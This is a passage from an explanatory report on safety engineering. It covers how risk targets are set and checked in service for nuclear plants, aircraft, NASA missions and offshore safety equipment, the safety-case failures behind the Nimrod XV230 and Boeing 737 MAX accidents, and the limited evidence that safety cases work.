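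Besides a failure probability, the standard sets minimum redundancy requirements for each level and recommends software development techniques, which become more demanding at higher levels. These techniques partly replace measurements that would require impractically long tests. A supplier who follows all the recommendations for level 4 has good reason to expect better software, but hasn't shown that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

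### Budgets for aircraft systems

Guidance for certifying large aircraft limits the average probability per flight hour of each "failure condition", meaning a malfunction with a particular effect on the flight. The limit is 10⁻⁹ for a condition that could destroy the aircraft, 10⁻⁷ for conditions classed as hazardous, which may seriously injure or kill a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for those classed as major.

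Historically, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one accident caused by system failure per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which set the strictest limit at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

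The equal shares let a team working on the brakes meet its budget without knowing the risk from the engines. But an aircraft with 1,000 such conditions could satisfy every budget and still carry ten times the intended total risk. The rules also require that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe. This protects passengers when a calculated probability is wrong, though one cause could still produce several failures.

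### Targets for new reactors

US designers of new reactors can derive their targets from a model of the whole plant. The industry-led Licensing Modernization Project published a method for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorsed it in 2020. Designers list the possible event sequences and estimate how often each would occur and what radiation dose it would cause at the site boundary. A sequence expected once in 100 years may cause a dose of at most 1 rem, and one expected once in 10,000 years at most 25 rem. Separate limits apply to the total risk to people living nearby.

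Suppose the main cooling fails once in 100 years, and the dose would be 25 rem if the backup cooling failed too. To limit that sequence to once in 10,000 years, the backup may fail at most once in 100 demands. The designer adopts this as a reliability target and decides which tests, quality standards and monitoring will support it.

In October 2024, the NRC proposed Part 53, a set of regulations that would extend risk-informed licensing to new reactors of any design. Congress had required a final rule by the end of 2027. Under the proposal, applicants would suggest their own overall measures of plant risk, with a target for each, for the NRC to approve or reject. This suits unfamiliar designs, for which core damage may not be a meaningful measure, but it would make plants harder to compare.

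The reactor method requires designers to add up the risks, while the aircraft budgets do not. It also depends more heavily on the plant's risk model, and therefore on that model's uncertainties. NASA's method is unusual in putting an explicit number on the risk its model omits. The other schemes deal with omitted risk mainly through redundancy and other design rules, which don't require anyone to guess its size.

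### NASA's 2025 guidance

In guidance published in 2025, Dezfuli and colleagues ask NASA to write down, before it judges a design, how much risk it will tolerate. They call this statement a mission's "risk posture". It covers each technical objective and everyone and everything the mission could harm, including the crew, ground staff, the public, equipment, and the environment on Earth and elsewhere. The assessed risks make up a separate "risk profile", which managers have to keep within the posture.

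The posture doesn't have to be numerical throughout. The guidance recommends a strict numerical limit for high-priority objectives, but a comparison with an earlier mission may be enough for medium priorities. At every priority level, the mission must also be as safe as reasonably practicable, and this is the only test for low priorities.

A numerical limit can begin as a comparison with an existing system. NASA first asked that vehicles taking crews to the International Space Station be at least as safe during ascent and return as the shuttle was at the end of its service. It then used the shuttle's risk model to convert this requirement into a limit of one lost crew in 300 missions.

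To set a posture, the acquirer compares several mission concepts, starting with the safest. If that concept's cost, schedule and other risks are tolerable, its safety level becomes the basis for the limits. Otherwise the acquirer considers the next safest. If none is acceptable, the acquirer looks for new concepts or relaxes its objectives. The provider may later choose a different design, as long as it stays within the limits.

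Engineers then divide the tolerated risk among the flight phases, and within each phase among the subsystems. At a low enough level, they replace the probabilities with technical and process requirements that can be verified directly. At each major review, the provider must update its assurance case and argue that the mission is still within the posture. According to the guidance, a risk model's results are not enough to establish this, partly because the model's assumptions imply further commitments.

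Basing limits on what is feasible avoids promises nobody can keep, but it can also weaken the limits. Dezfuli and colleagues acknowledge that their diagram of the process leaves out the case in which NASA finds its first limits unachievable and decides to accept more risk. A written posture would at least record that the limits had changed. The document is guidance that NASA could use as a template for binding rules, so it doesn't bind a programme by itself.

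### Guarding against optimistic numbers

One objection to allocation is that analysts know in advance which result they need. An analyst who knows that the trains must fail less than 1.56% of the time has a reason to classify the worn seal as harmless, or to find a database with a more favourable figure. The calculated risk will then be acceptable regardless of how reliable the equipment is.

Stating a tolerance doesn't solve this, because the distribution can be optimistic too. In the ammonia exercise, competent teams' estimates for some accidents differed by far more than a factor of ten. If analysts make their distributions too narrow, commitments assigned a 10% chance of failure will fail more than 10% of the time.

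Allocation shows a reviewer what to examine. Youngblood and Dezfuli suggest asking what analysts had to take credit for in a model to reach its target, and being sceptical of extremely low failure probabilities. After US nuclear plants reported their risk estimates under the NRC's 1988 programme, a database recorded which safety functions and backup systems each plant had relied on. Reviewers could use it to compare a plant's reported risk with its actual redundancy.

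A reviewer can also test how much depends on a single credit. Suppose the two-train company says that using different crews will reduce the common-cause share from 5% to 2.5%, but the share actually falls only to 4%. The highest tolerable p then drops from 0.022 to 0.0177, and the chance of exceeding it rises from 14% to 26%. The plant's own tests would take decades to show which figure is right, so the company should choose a design that complies even if the share falls only to 4%.

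Another defence is to cap what people may claim. IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the safety integrity standard, limits the claim for an ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction in risk unless its builders meet the standard's requirements for safety systems. A cap can understate how much a very good system reduces risk, but it prevents a designer from filling a gap in the safety argument by claiming another factor of ten.

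The safety performance margin can also tempt a provider not to look for new ways the launcher could fail, if it expects penalties for exceeding its risk requirement. When engineers discover such a failure, the vehicle is as dangerous as before, but the risk moves from the unmodelled part of the total to the modelled part, which may then exceed its requirement. If it does, NASA expects the provider to reduce the risk, or to negotiate a new requirement if changes in the organisation or programme justify a smaller margin. The acquirer can reduce the temptation by searching for failures itself and by giving the provider time to correct whatever either side finds.

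## Checking the commitments in service

Suppose the two-train company gives each train its own maintenance crew and commits to a failure probability of at most 0.022 per train. It then has to find out whether the trains meet this commitment.

The whole protection system fails too rarely for the company to check its reliability directly. Staff test both trains once a month, so a system exactly at its limit would fail a test about once in 83 years, and one ten times worse about once in eight years. Failures of single trains are frequent enough to count. A train at its limit fails about once every four years, so if both are at their limits, the company can expect a failure in one or the other about every two years.

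Youngblood and Dezfuli arrange such checks in a hierarchy, from the whole function at the top, through subsystems, components and human actions, down to management and written procedures. Results from higher levels are more convincing but take longer to collect. For a large system, tests may show only that a function can succeed with some margin, so engineers have to infer its reliability from analysis and lower-level tests.

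### The Maintenance Rule

American nuclear plants mostly measure the performance of trains and components. Under the Maintenance Rule, which the NRC issued in 1991 and put into effect in 1996, each operator identifies the equipment that matters to safety and sets criteria for its performance. For example, an operator might allow a pump no more than two failures in two years. While the equipment meets its criteria, the operator continues preventive maintenance. If the equipment falls short, the operator has to look for the cause, set goals for improvement and monitor the equipment against them until its performance recovers.

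The operator must also review the whole programme at least every two years and balance the failures that maintenance prevents against the time that equipment is out of service for maintenance. For example, a pump that mechanics overhaul every month might pass all its tests but be disassembled when it is needed.

Operators choose their own criteria, so a lenient one can hide a decline in performance. Failure counts also don't show how much the failures matter, because a second failed pump may be a minor problem at one plant and a serious danger at another.

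### The Mitigating Systems Performance Index

The NRC's Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) converts failures and outages into a change in core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per year. It replaced older indicators in 2006, after a trial at 20 plants that began in 2002. NRC staff had objected that the older indicators used the same limits regardless of a system's effect on risk. A fault in a support system could also count twice, once against the support system and once against the system it served.

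The index covers emergency power, three cooling functions and the support systems they need. As a training module, NRC's *Mitigating System Performance Index (MSPI)*, explains, each system's index is the sum of two parts, calculated over the previous three years:

MSPI = Σ B × (U − U₀) + Σ B × (R − R₀)

U is the share of the reactor's operating time that a train spends out of service for maintenance or testing, and R is the probability that a component fails when needed. U₀ and R₀ are the baseline values. The plant's risk model gives B, the Birnbaum importance, which is the core damage frequency if the equipment never worked minus the frequency if it always worked.

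Take a hypothetical plant with two backup pumps, each with a B of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The baseline is one failure in 200 demands and an outage share of 1%. In three years the pumps fail three times in 100 demands and spend 1.4% of the time out of service. The raw failure rate is 3%, but the NRC combines the plant's count with industry experience. If that experience has the weight of one failure in 200 demands, R is (3 + 1)/(100 + 200), or 1.33%. For the two pumps together:

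- outages add 2 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.004 = 4 × 10⁻⁷;
- failures add 2 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0083 = 8.3 × 10⁻⁷.

The total is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which the NRC classes as white.

| Increase in core damage frequency per year | Colour |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Green |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | White |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Yellow |
| Above 10⁻⁴ | Red |

A plant whose results are all green receives only routine inspections, and the other colours lead to progressively more intensive ones. The two parts of the index can offset each other. If the pumps had been out of service only 0.6% of the time, the same three failures would have left the index green at 4.3 × 10⁻⁷. This offsetting is reasonable in a measure of risk, but it means the result can be green even when the pumps are unreliable.

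The calculation leaves out some dangers. *Mitigating System Performance Index*, an early NRC definition of the index, left four conditions to inspectors: several components failing at once, common-cause failures, faults that normal tests can't detect, and failures of non-active components. Common-cause failures made up most of the risk in the two-train plant. The index also counts outages only when they are for maintenance or testing. If a test reveals that a pump has been out of order for a month, the operator records one failure, whereas a precursor analysis would count the whole month.

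### Changing the test interval offshore

Norwegian oil and gas companies use service records to decide how often to test safety equipment. A smoke detector or shutdown valve can fail without anyone noticing until the next test or emergency. If these hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per hour and staff test every τ hours, each failure goes undetected for τ/2 hours on average, so the chance that the equipment is not working at a random moment is about λτ/2. More frequent tests can therefore make up for a higher failure rate.

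*Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008), written for the research institute SINTEF, describes how to check failures in service against the design assumptions. For each group of similar components, the operator multiplies the failure rate assumed in the design by the number of components and the time in service. The result is the expected number of hidden failures, which becomes the target. If the number found equals the target, performance is acceptable, although the operator should still consider removing the cause. If it is higher, the operator should analyse the causes and take measures to reduce future failures. If it is lower, the operator may be justified in testing less often.

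Some companies had instead tracked the fraction of tests that failed, often against a fixed limit. Hauge and Lundteigen advise caution with this measure because rarely tested equipment has more time to fail between tests.

In one example, a plant has 800 smoke detectors with a design failure rate of 0.8 per million hours. At that rate, staff should find about 11 hidden failures in two years, but they find only two. The observed rate is 0.14 per million hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.025 to 0.45. The operator may consider doubling the test interval if the observed rate is less than half the design rate and the whole confidence interval lies below the design rate, as is the case here.

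Suppose the operator goes from yearly tests to one every two years. The design allowed each detector to be dead 0.35% of the time. After the change, the figure is about 0.12% at the observed failure rate, but 0.39% at the top of the confidence interval, slightly worse than the design allowed. This can happen because the rule compares the upper limit of the failure rate with the full design rate, not half of it. The decision also depends on good records. If staff had failed to report four more hidden failures, the true count of six would not have justified doubling the interval.

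Smaller groups provide less evidence, so Hauge and Lundteigen use a Bayesian update to combine the plant's record with the design estimate, and they allow smaller changes to the test interval. Their example is a group of 35 blowdown valves, which release gas in an emergency. Staff test the valves yearly and, at the design failure rate, would expect to find 2.7 hidden failures in three years. Hauge and Lundteigen calculate the new interval for zero failures and for one. The table extends their procedure to higher counts and adds the probability of each result.

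| Hidden failures in three years | New test interval | Chance if valves are as designed | Chance if they fail twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months | 7% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 18 months | 19% | 3% |
| 2 or 3 | 12 months | 47% | 19% |
| 4 to 6 | 9 months | 26% | 49% |
| 7 or more | 6 months | 2% | 29% |

Valves that perform exactly as designed have only about an even chance of keeping their test interval, while valves that fail twice as often have a 22% chance of keeping or lengthening theirs. Hauge and Lundteigen call their approach conservative because it requires strong evidence for a large change. This protects the plant when the operator wants to test less often, but it can delay the return to more frequent testing when equipment gets worse.

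Vatn (2024), in *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data*, proposes a more cautious estimate, set so that the true failure rate has only about a 30% chance of exceeding it. Vatn also reduces the weight of older evidence by a tenth at each update, so that years of good results don't hide wear. With an update every three years, evidence from 30 years ago would have about a third of its original weight.

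SINTEF has since revised its guidance, most recently in *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023). A related paper, *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* (2020), adds the option of comparing the equipment's probability of failure with the maximum its safety function can tolerate. An operator could then keep the same test interval for a valve that fails more often than its designers assumed but is still reliable enough for its safety function.

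### False alarms and missed decline

A target equal to the expected number of failures produces many false alarms. Another of Hauge and Lundteigen's examples has 500 smoke detectors, 4.4 expected failures a year and a target of four. Even if the detectors are exactly as reliable as their designers assumed, failures will exceed the target in 44% of years. A higher trigger reduces false alarms but misses more real deterioration.

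| Trigger for a review | False alarm if detectors are as designed | Missed if the failure rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more failures in one year | 44% | 6% |
| 7 or more in one year | 15% | 23% |
| 9 or more in one year | 3% | 49% |
| 20 or more in three years | 5% | 9% |

A three-year count separates good equipment from bad much better than any of the one-year counts, but the operator may have to wait three years for the alarm. The operator can use both, with a high trigger on the one-year count for sudden changes and a lower yearly average on the three-year count for slow ones. For a group as small as the 35 valves, even three years of data can't separate good equipment from bad this well.

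Tracking more indicators makes false alarms more common. If a plant has ten independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 40%.

The NRC designed its index to avoid false alarms. Its training module describes a system in which three failures are normal over three years, so two or four would be unremarkable. A trigger at four would go off 35% of the time even if nothing had changed. The NRC therefore caps the contribution of the most risk-significant failure at 5 × 10⁻⁷, so one failure more than expected can't turn a system white by itself. Conversely, a system with little effect on the calculated risk could deteriorate badly and stay green, so it becomes white if it exceeds a maximum number of failures, whatever the index is.

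These precautions also make it harder to detect pumps that have deteriorated. With normal outages, the two backup pumps in the earlier example would need four failures in three years to turn white. Healthy pumps would have less than a 0.2% chance of this. Pumps that had become five times as likely to fail would have only a 24% chance, even though their true risk would be well into the white band.

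The right balance depends on what happens after an alarm. On a Norwegian platform, engineers respond to a count above target by looking for a cause, which is worth doing fairly often. A white result at an American plant is public and brings extra inspections, so the NRC has more reason to avoid false alarms. A plant can still set its own stricter trigger and investigate before the regulator does.

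### Whether the indicators give warning

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to show how often indicators change beforehand, but individual cases show that indicators can miss a grave danger. When workers found the corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse in 2002, the plant's indicators were green. The MSPI, which did not exist yet, would probably not have helped, because it doesn't measure corrosion of the reactor vessel.

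King reports that the average yearly number of indicators worse than green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. All of the later ones involved disturbances to plant operation, which implies that no American plant had a white MSPI result in those ten years. Yet the accident precursors from the same decade include many failed diesel generators, which are part of the emergency power that the index covers.

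The generators may have been reliable on average, since one failure with serious consequences doesn't prove a decline. But the long run of green results is weak evidence that no system got worse, because this kind of index can miss a lot.

The NRC is now reducing its separate checks on this information. In March 2026 it approved ending the dedicated inspections of maintenance effectiveness and indicator accuracy and moving their most important parts into other inspections. King notes that inspectors had found few errors in the indicators, and that very few of those affected how the NRC classed a plant. The commission's decision, in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), lets staff readjust inspections if safety performance declines significantly. That safeguard works only if someone notices the decline, and with fewer inspections the NRC will depend more on indicators that may be slow to show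 it. Further changes may follow. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules for existing and new reactors.

### Responding to a shortfall

An operator that misses a commitment should first find out why. Hauge and Lundteigen cite pressure transmitters that fail because of a repeated calibration error and valves that fail because of sand. More frequent tests would reveal these failures sooner but wouldn't remove the cause, which could disable several components at once. Extra tests can also wear out equipment or give technicians more chances to make mistakes. The operator should instead correct the calibration or deal with the sand.

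If the equipment can't reach the promised level at a reasonable cost, the operator may be able to change the commitment. Suppose the two trains fail ten times in their next 200 tests, and their updated mean failure probability is 0.030, above the promised 0.022. The operator can't just promise 0.030, because the plant would then exceed its accident limit. It could improve the reactor's temperature control to halve overheating incidents, which would raise the highest tolerable failure probability to 0.035. The operator would then loosen the commitment for the trains and add one for the temperature control. There would still be about a one in four chance that the trains' failure probability was above 0.035, so the operator might have to improve them as well.

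A change to the equipment can affect the safety case. The standards IEC 61508 and 61511 require engineers who modify a safety system's hardware or software to return to the relevant stage of design, which may mean repeating the hazard analysis.

Some events should reopen the whole case even when every indicator is within its target. Suppose both trains fail the same monthly test in the fifth year, and neither has failed before. At the promised level, the company would expect two or three train failures by then, so the count is normal. But the two trains should fail together only about once in 83 years. The company should find out whether the failures had a shared cause that using separate crews did not prevent. Until it knows, it has little reason to rely on either the common-cause share in its risk model or the commitment derived from that share.

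## Safety cases that failed, and whether safety cases work

Monitoring can correct a safety case only if equipment fails in small ways first. If the mistake concerns a rare fire, or how pilots will react to a fault they have never seen, the first sign of it may be an accident. Investigators have traced two such mistakes in detail, one involving Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, and the other the Boeing 737 MAX. The Nimrod had a formal safety case. US regulators certify airliners under detailed rules instead, but Boeing still had to argue from evidence that each hazard was tolerable.

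### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and reported its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Most of the wreckage disappeared, so the inquiry had to infer the cause. Fuel probably overflowed during refuelling, collected in a compartment beside a fuel tank and ignited on a duct that carried hot air from the engines. The manufacturers had created this hazard in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, adding a cooling system to it in about 1979 and installing permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. The compartment had no fire suppression system.

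Regulations from 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems listed the fire hazard from the duct as H73 but never properly assessed it. According to the review's executive summary, when the company handed over its work in 2004, 40% of the hazards on its list were still "Open" and 30% were "Unclassified", and H73 was both. The review concluded that BAE Systems deliberately hid from its customer how much of the work was unfinished. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the company's reports. The project team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge, then classified H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army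 Technology, the team's leader told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

These decisions reflected a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Under the 3/n bound, 30 years without a fire of this kind would show, with 95% confidence, only that the fleet should expect fewer than one every ten years on average. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old in 2004, so the bound for aircraft with that equipment is one fire every five years. Both figures assume that conditions stayed the same, but the aircraft were getting older and flying more demanding missions.

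The record also contained warnings. Crews had seen fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and come to regard them as normal. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, criticises managers for not monitoring trends in leaks or analysing past duct failures. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The ministry rejected a recommendation for a system to warn crews of hot-air leaks. A parliamentary answer of June 2007, copied in the forum post *Nimrod Information*, called the rupture "an isolated incident". The ministry had fitted new ducts, which it expected to last because the old one had gone 25 years without a fault.

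Fitting new ducts was a reasonable remedy for a worn duct. But the rupture also showed that hot air could escape near fuel pipes, which was evidence about H73, and nobody reopened the safety case in response. NASA's precursor teams would have called this a failure to generalise.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He made this judgement in hindsight, but it is fairly convincing because the analysts had already identified the hazard. Even a reader who knew nothing about aircraft could have noticed that 40% of the entries were unfinished.

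It is harder to say how much of the blame belongs to the safety case itself, because a better one might also have gone unread. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20% in five years while the Nimrods flew more missions in Iraq and Afghanistan. A 1998 review had warned that shrinking resources threatened the fleet's safety, and officials dismissed its concerns as "crew-room level" comment.

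### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds, using an existing procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing had therefore rated unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", not "catastrophic".

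The "major" rating relied on an optimistic assumption about pilots. Because the ban on single failures that could cause a catastrophe doesn't cover conditions rated "major", Boeing could let MCAS act on one sensor instead of two.

The assumption was doubtful for reasons Boeing could have tested. A faulty sensor also sets off other warnings, and Good Morning America reports the NTSB's finding that pilots in both MAX crashes faced several alarms at once. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. In its final report, the House Transportation Committee describes a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, which is openly hostile to Boeing, but this evidence came from the company's own tests.

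In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive on 7 November about how pilots should respond. On 3 December, it completed a risk calculation by its standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The analysts forecast about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected MCAS. News reports give the main inputs:

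- a fleet of 4,800 aircraft (FlightGlobal);
- a fleet life of about 45 years (Good Morning America);
- 99 crews in 100 reacting successfully within ten seconds (AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019)).

This works out to one crash every three years. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying. Its head, Steve Dickson, later defended the decision before Congress. Aerospace America reports that the agency had believed its directive to pilots was sufficient. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, bringing total deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the fleet only after this crash.

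The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to react in time. If one in ten failed, the same calculation would give 150 crashes. The FAA already had some evidence against its figure. Indonesian investigators had reported in late November that the Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight and that the crew recovered, so the known record was one recovery and one crash. If 99 crews in 100 could cope, there would be about 99 recoveries for each crash, and the chance of a crash by the second encounter would be only 2%. Other crews may have recovered without anyone recognising the fault, but the analysts had little reason to assume dozens of such cases.

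The forecast would also have looked much less alarming over a few months than over 45 years. Boeing had delivered fewer than 400 of the 4,800 aircraft. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over the aircraft's working lives, and each aircraft flew for 20 to 45 years, the chance of a crash in the 14 weeks after the calculation was about 1%. An official who expected a software correction within months might have found that tolerable. The Ethiopian crash suggests that even this forecast underestimated the risk, especially since it did not account for the directive, which should have made a crash less likely.

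In the Nimrod case, officials accepted a hazard without a proper analysis, whereas the FAA had an analysis with an alarming result and still let the aircraft stay in service. A risk-informed approach allows officials to make that decision, but they need a good reason to believe that their interim measure works. The FAA's measure relied on the pilots' response, which was the most doubtful input in its calculation.

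The National Academies later reviewed the FAA's method and made 13 recommendations. According to Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*, the weaknesses included insufficient training and expertise, and guidance that the public could not easily obtain. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* notes that the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 calculation with the panel. The panel could therefore assess the method but not how the agency had used it in this case.

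### Leveson's objection

Leveson, who developed STPA, published the best-known criticism of safety cases, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, in 2011. Leveson's main objection is that safety cases invite confirmation bias in both the people who write them and the people who judge them. A regulator who starts from the developers' argument may adopt their way of thinking instead of challenging it. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

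Haddon-Cave, who had studied military safety cases, made much the same complaint in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He called them "self-fulfilling prophesies" that tend to give the customer the answer it wants. The Ministry of Defence, the customer for the Nimrod's safety case, also needed the aircraft, whose replacement was late. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, citing research for the claim that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

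Some engineers doubt that safety cases are more prone to confirmation bias than other methods. In 2014, on a mailing list for safety specialists, Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. A later message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that its writer had seen no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases.

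The 737 MAX weakens Ladkin's argument, because it showed that civil aviation is not immune to this bias. Boeing employees carried out certification tasks on the FAA's behalf, and a convenient assumption about pilots went uncorrected throughout the process, which did not use a safety case. But this doesn't support Leveson's argument against safety cases in particular, because it suggests that the bias comes largely from having people judge a system they want to approve, whatever form their argument takes. A safety case could still make the bias worse by starting from a favourable conclusion, though nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

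### Independent review and defeaters

The usual defence against bias is independent review, and QinetiQ was nominally the Nimrod's independent adviser. Its failure shows that a reviewer has to read the evidence, know enough to question it and be free to refuse approval. Haddon-Cave quotes Tim Kelly, a safety case researcher at the University of York, who observed that the skills to challenge a safety case are often missing even where the skills to write one are present.

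Nobody at the Nimrod's base had taken part in preparing its safety case, and few there knew it existed. Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write their own cases with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers, keep them short, and call them "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming safety. The people who maintain an aircraft know things about leaks and worn parts that its manufacturer may not. But the manufacturer knows the design best, so an operator who writes the case alone could miss different hazards. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly.

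In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) make the search for contrary evidence part of the argument. Their method, Assurance 2.0, has developers look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. The developers record and investigate each one, then either show that it is wrong or change the system or the argument. If they can't resolve it, they record it as a residual doubt, and someone has to decide openly whether the risk is acceptable.

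For the 737 MAX, the claim would have been that pilots can counter unwanted MCAS activation within a few seconds. One defeater is that the faulty sensor also triggers other alarms, which could delay the pilots' diagnosis. Another is that the pilots have never heard of MCAS. Boeing could have resolved both by timing the responses of ordinary airline crews in a simulator, with all the alarms and no advance warning.

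Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim. One way to measure this is to compare how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose the Nimrod's defenders had claimed that the fleet would suffer a fire of this kind only once in 1,000 years, when the true rate was once in 30 years. The chance of 30 years without such a fire is about 97% at the claimed rate and 37% at the true one. The clean record is only 2.6 times as likely at the claimed rate as at the true one, so it should have done little to reassure anyone with good reason to worry about the duct.

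Defeaters show a reviewer the known doubts and what the developers did about each. They don't ensure that developers think of the right doubts or disclose awkward results, or that anyone acts. The open entries in the Nimrod's hazard list were in effect unresolved defeaters, and three organisations let them pass. A rule that nobody may sign a case while a serious doubt remains open would have done more to protect the Nimrod than a better way of recording doubts, although a project team under pressure could still have closed H73 by calling it tolerable.

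Other researchers have tried to calculate a single figure for the confidence that a safety argument deserves. Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such proposals for NASA and found little evidence that any of them would be trustworthy in practice. The designers usually offered one example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study, and Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques can also produce implausible answers. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of a statement such as "94% confidence in the argument" unless it comes with an explanation of what the number measures.

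### What accident reports can show

An accident report can establish how a safety argument failed in one case. Investigators can read internal documents, compel or persuade witnesses to talk, and compare what people knew with what they wrote. Without the Nimrod inquiry, few outsiders would have known that the independent adviser had not read the reports. Such findings disprove the claim that a signed safety case, or an independent signature, guarantees a sound argument.

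Reports like these can't show how often safety cases fail, because governments commission them after disasters. When a safety case leads engineers to remove a hazard, there is no accident to investigate. Success stories, such as the one about the platform with the missing shutdown valves, have the opposite bias. Nobody knows whether an ordinary inspection would have found the same fault.

The faults that investigators find in a safety case after an accident may also be common in the safety cases of systems that never have one. Haddon-Cave listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases in general, including excessive length, obscure language and routine outsourcing to consultants. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard similar complaints about the railways. If most safety cases in a sector have these shortcomings, the shortcomings alone can't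 explain why one aircraft exploded and others did not. To find out which shortcomings matter, researchers would have to compare the safety cases of systems that had accidents with those of similar systems that did not.

### Studies of safety cases

Very few studies have tested whether safety cases reduce accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the research in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* and judged the evidence for the value of safety cases to be weak. They found many papers on how to write, draw and automate safety cases, but very little on whether safety cases make systems safer than spending the same money in another way. All three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they had no obvious motive to be harsh.

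The existing studies mostly collect examples and opinions:

| Study | Design | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) | 12 examples of use from several industries, plus a review of evaluation methods | How organisations use safety cases |
| A 2017 follow-up by the same researchers | Literature review and interviews | What practitioners believe the benefits are |
| *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) | Interviews with nine practitioners and experts | Perceived benefits and difficulties |

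The nine people in the 2018 study generally found safety cases useful for communicating safety arguments and managing safety issues across disciplines. They complained of poor software tools, weak links with the rest of the development process and a shortage of experienced staff. Their opinions are informative, but people who have spent years on a method may overrate it. None of the three designs measures accidents or counts the flaws that reviewers find. Habli and colleagues consider accounts of large projects that used safety cases successfully, such as the Channel Tunnel, to be little more than detailed anecdotes.

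Safety cases may still be useful despite this lack of evidence, and Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities are equally untested. The main alternative is to follow detailed standards, and Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, credits the standard for airliner software with an excellent record. At that time, investigators had traced no serious incident to software that failed to meet its requirements, although they had traced some to wrong requirements. MCAS was a later example of wrong requirements. A good record is also weak evidence about a new kind of system that nobody could have planned for when the standard was written. An explicit argument should in theory help most with such systems.

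A direct test of whether safety cases reduce accidents would need a lot of data. Suppose plants without safety cases average one serious accident per 100 years of operation, and safety cases halve that rate. Researchers would need about 4,600 years of plant operation in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They would expect about 46 accidents without safety cases and 23 with them. With 100 plants in each group, the study would take 46 years, and the two groups would have to be alike in every other important respect.

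Habli and colleagues therefore suggest studying the steps by which a safety case is supposed to make a system safer. In one of their examples, researchers would compare a structured safety case for aircraft software with a detailed hazard log and with the documents that the existing standard requires. They would use surveys, interviews and observation to see which approach gave engineers the best understanding of how the software could contribute to hazards, and then track safety incidents for five years. Habli and colleagues expect such a study to be expensive, and doubt that managers would pay to do the same assurance work several times. They think it would be more practical to observe a single real project closely, though this would lack a comparison group.

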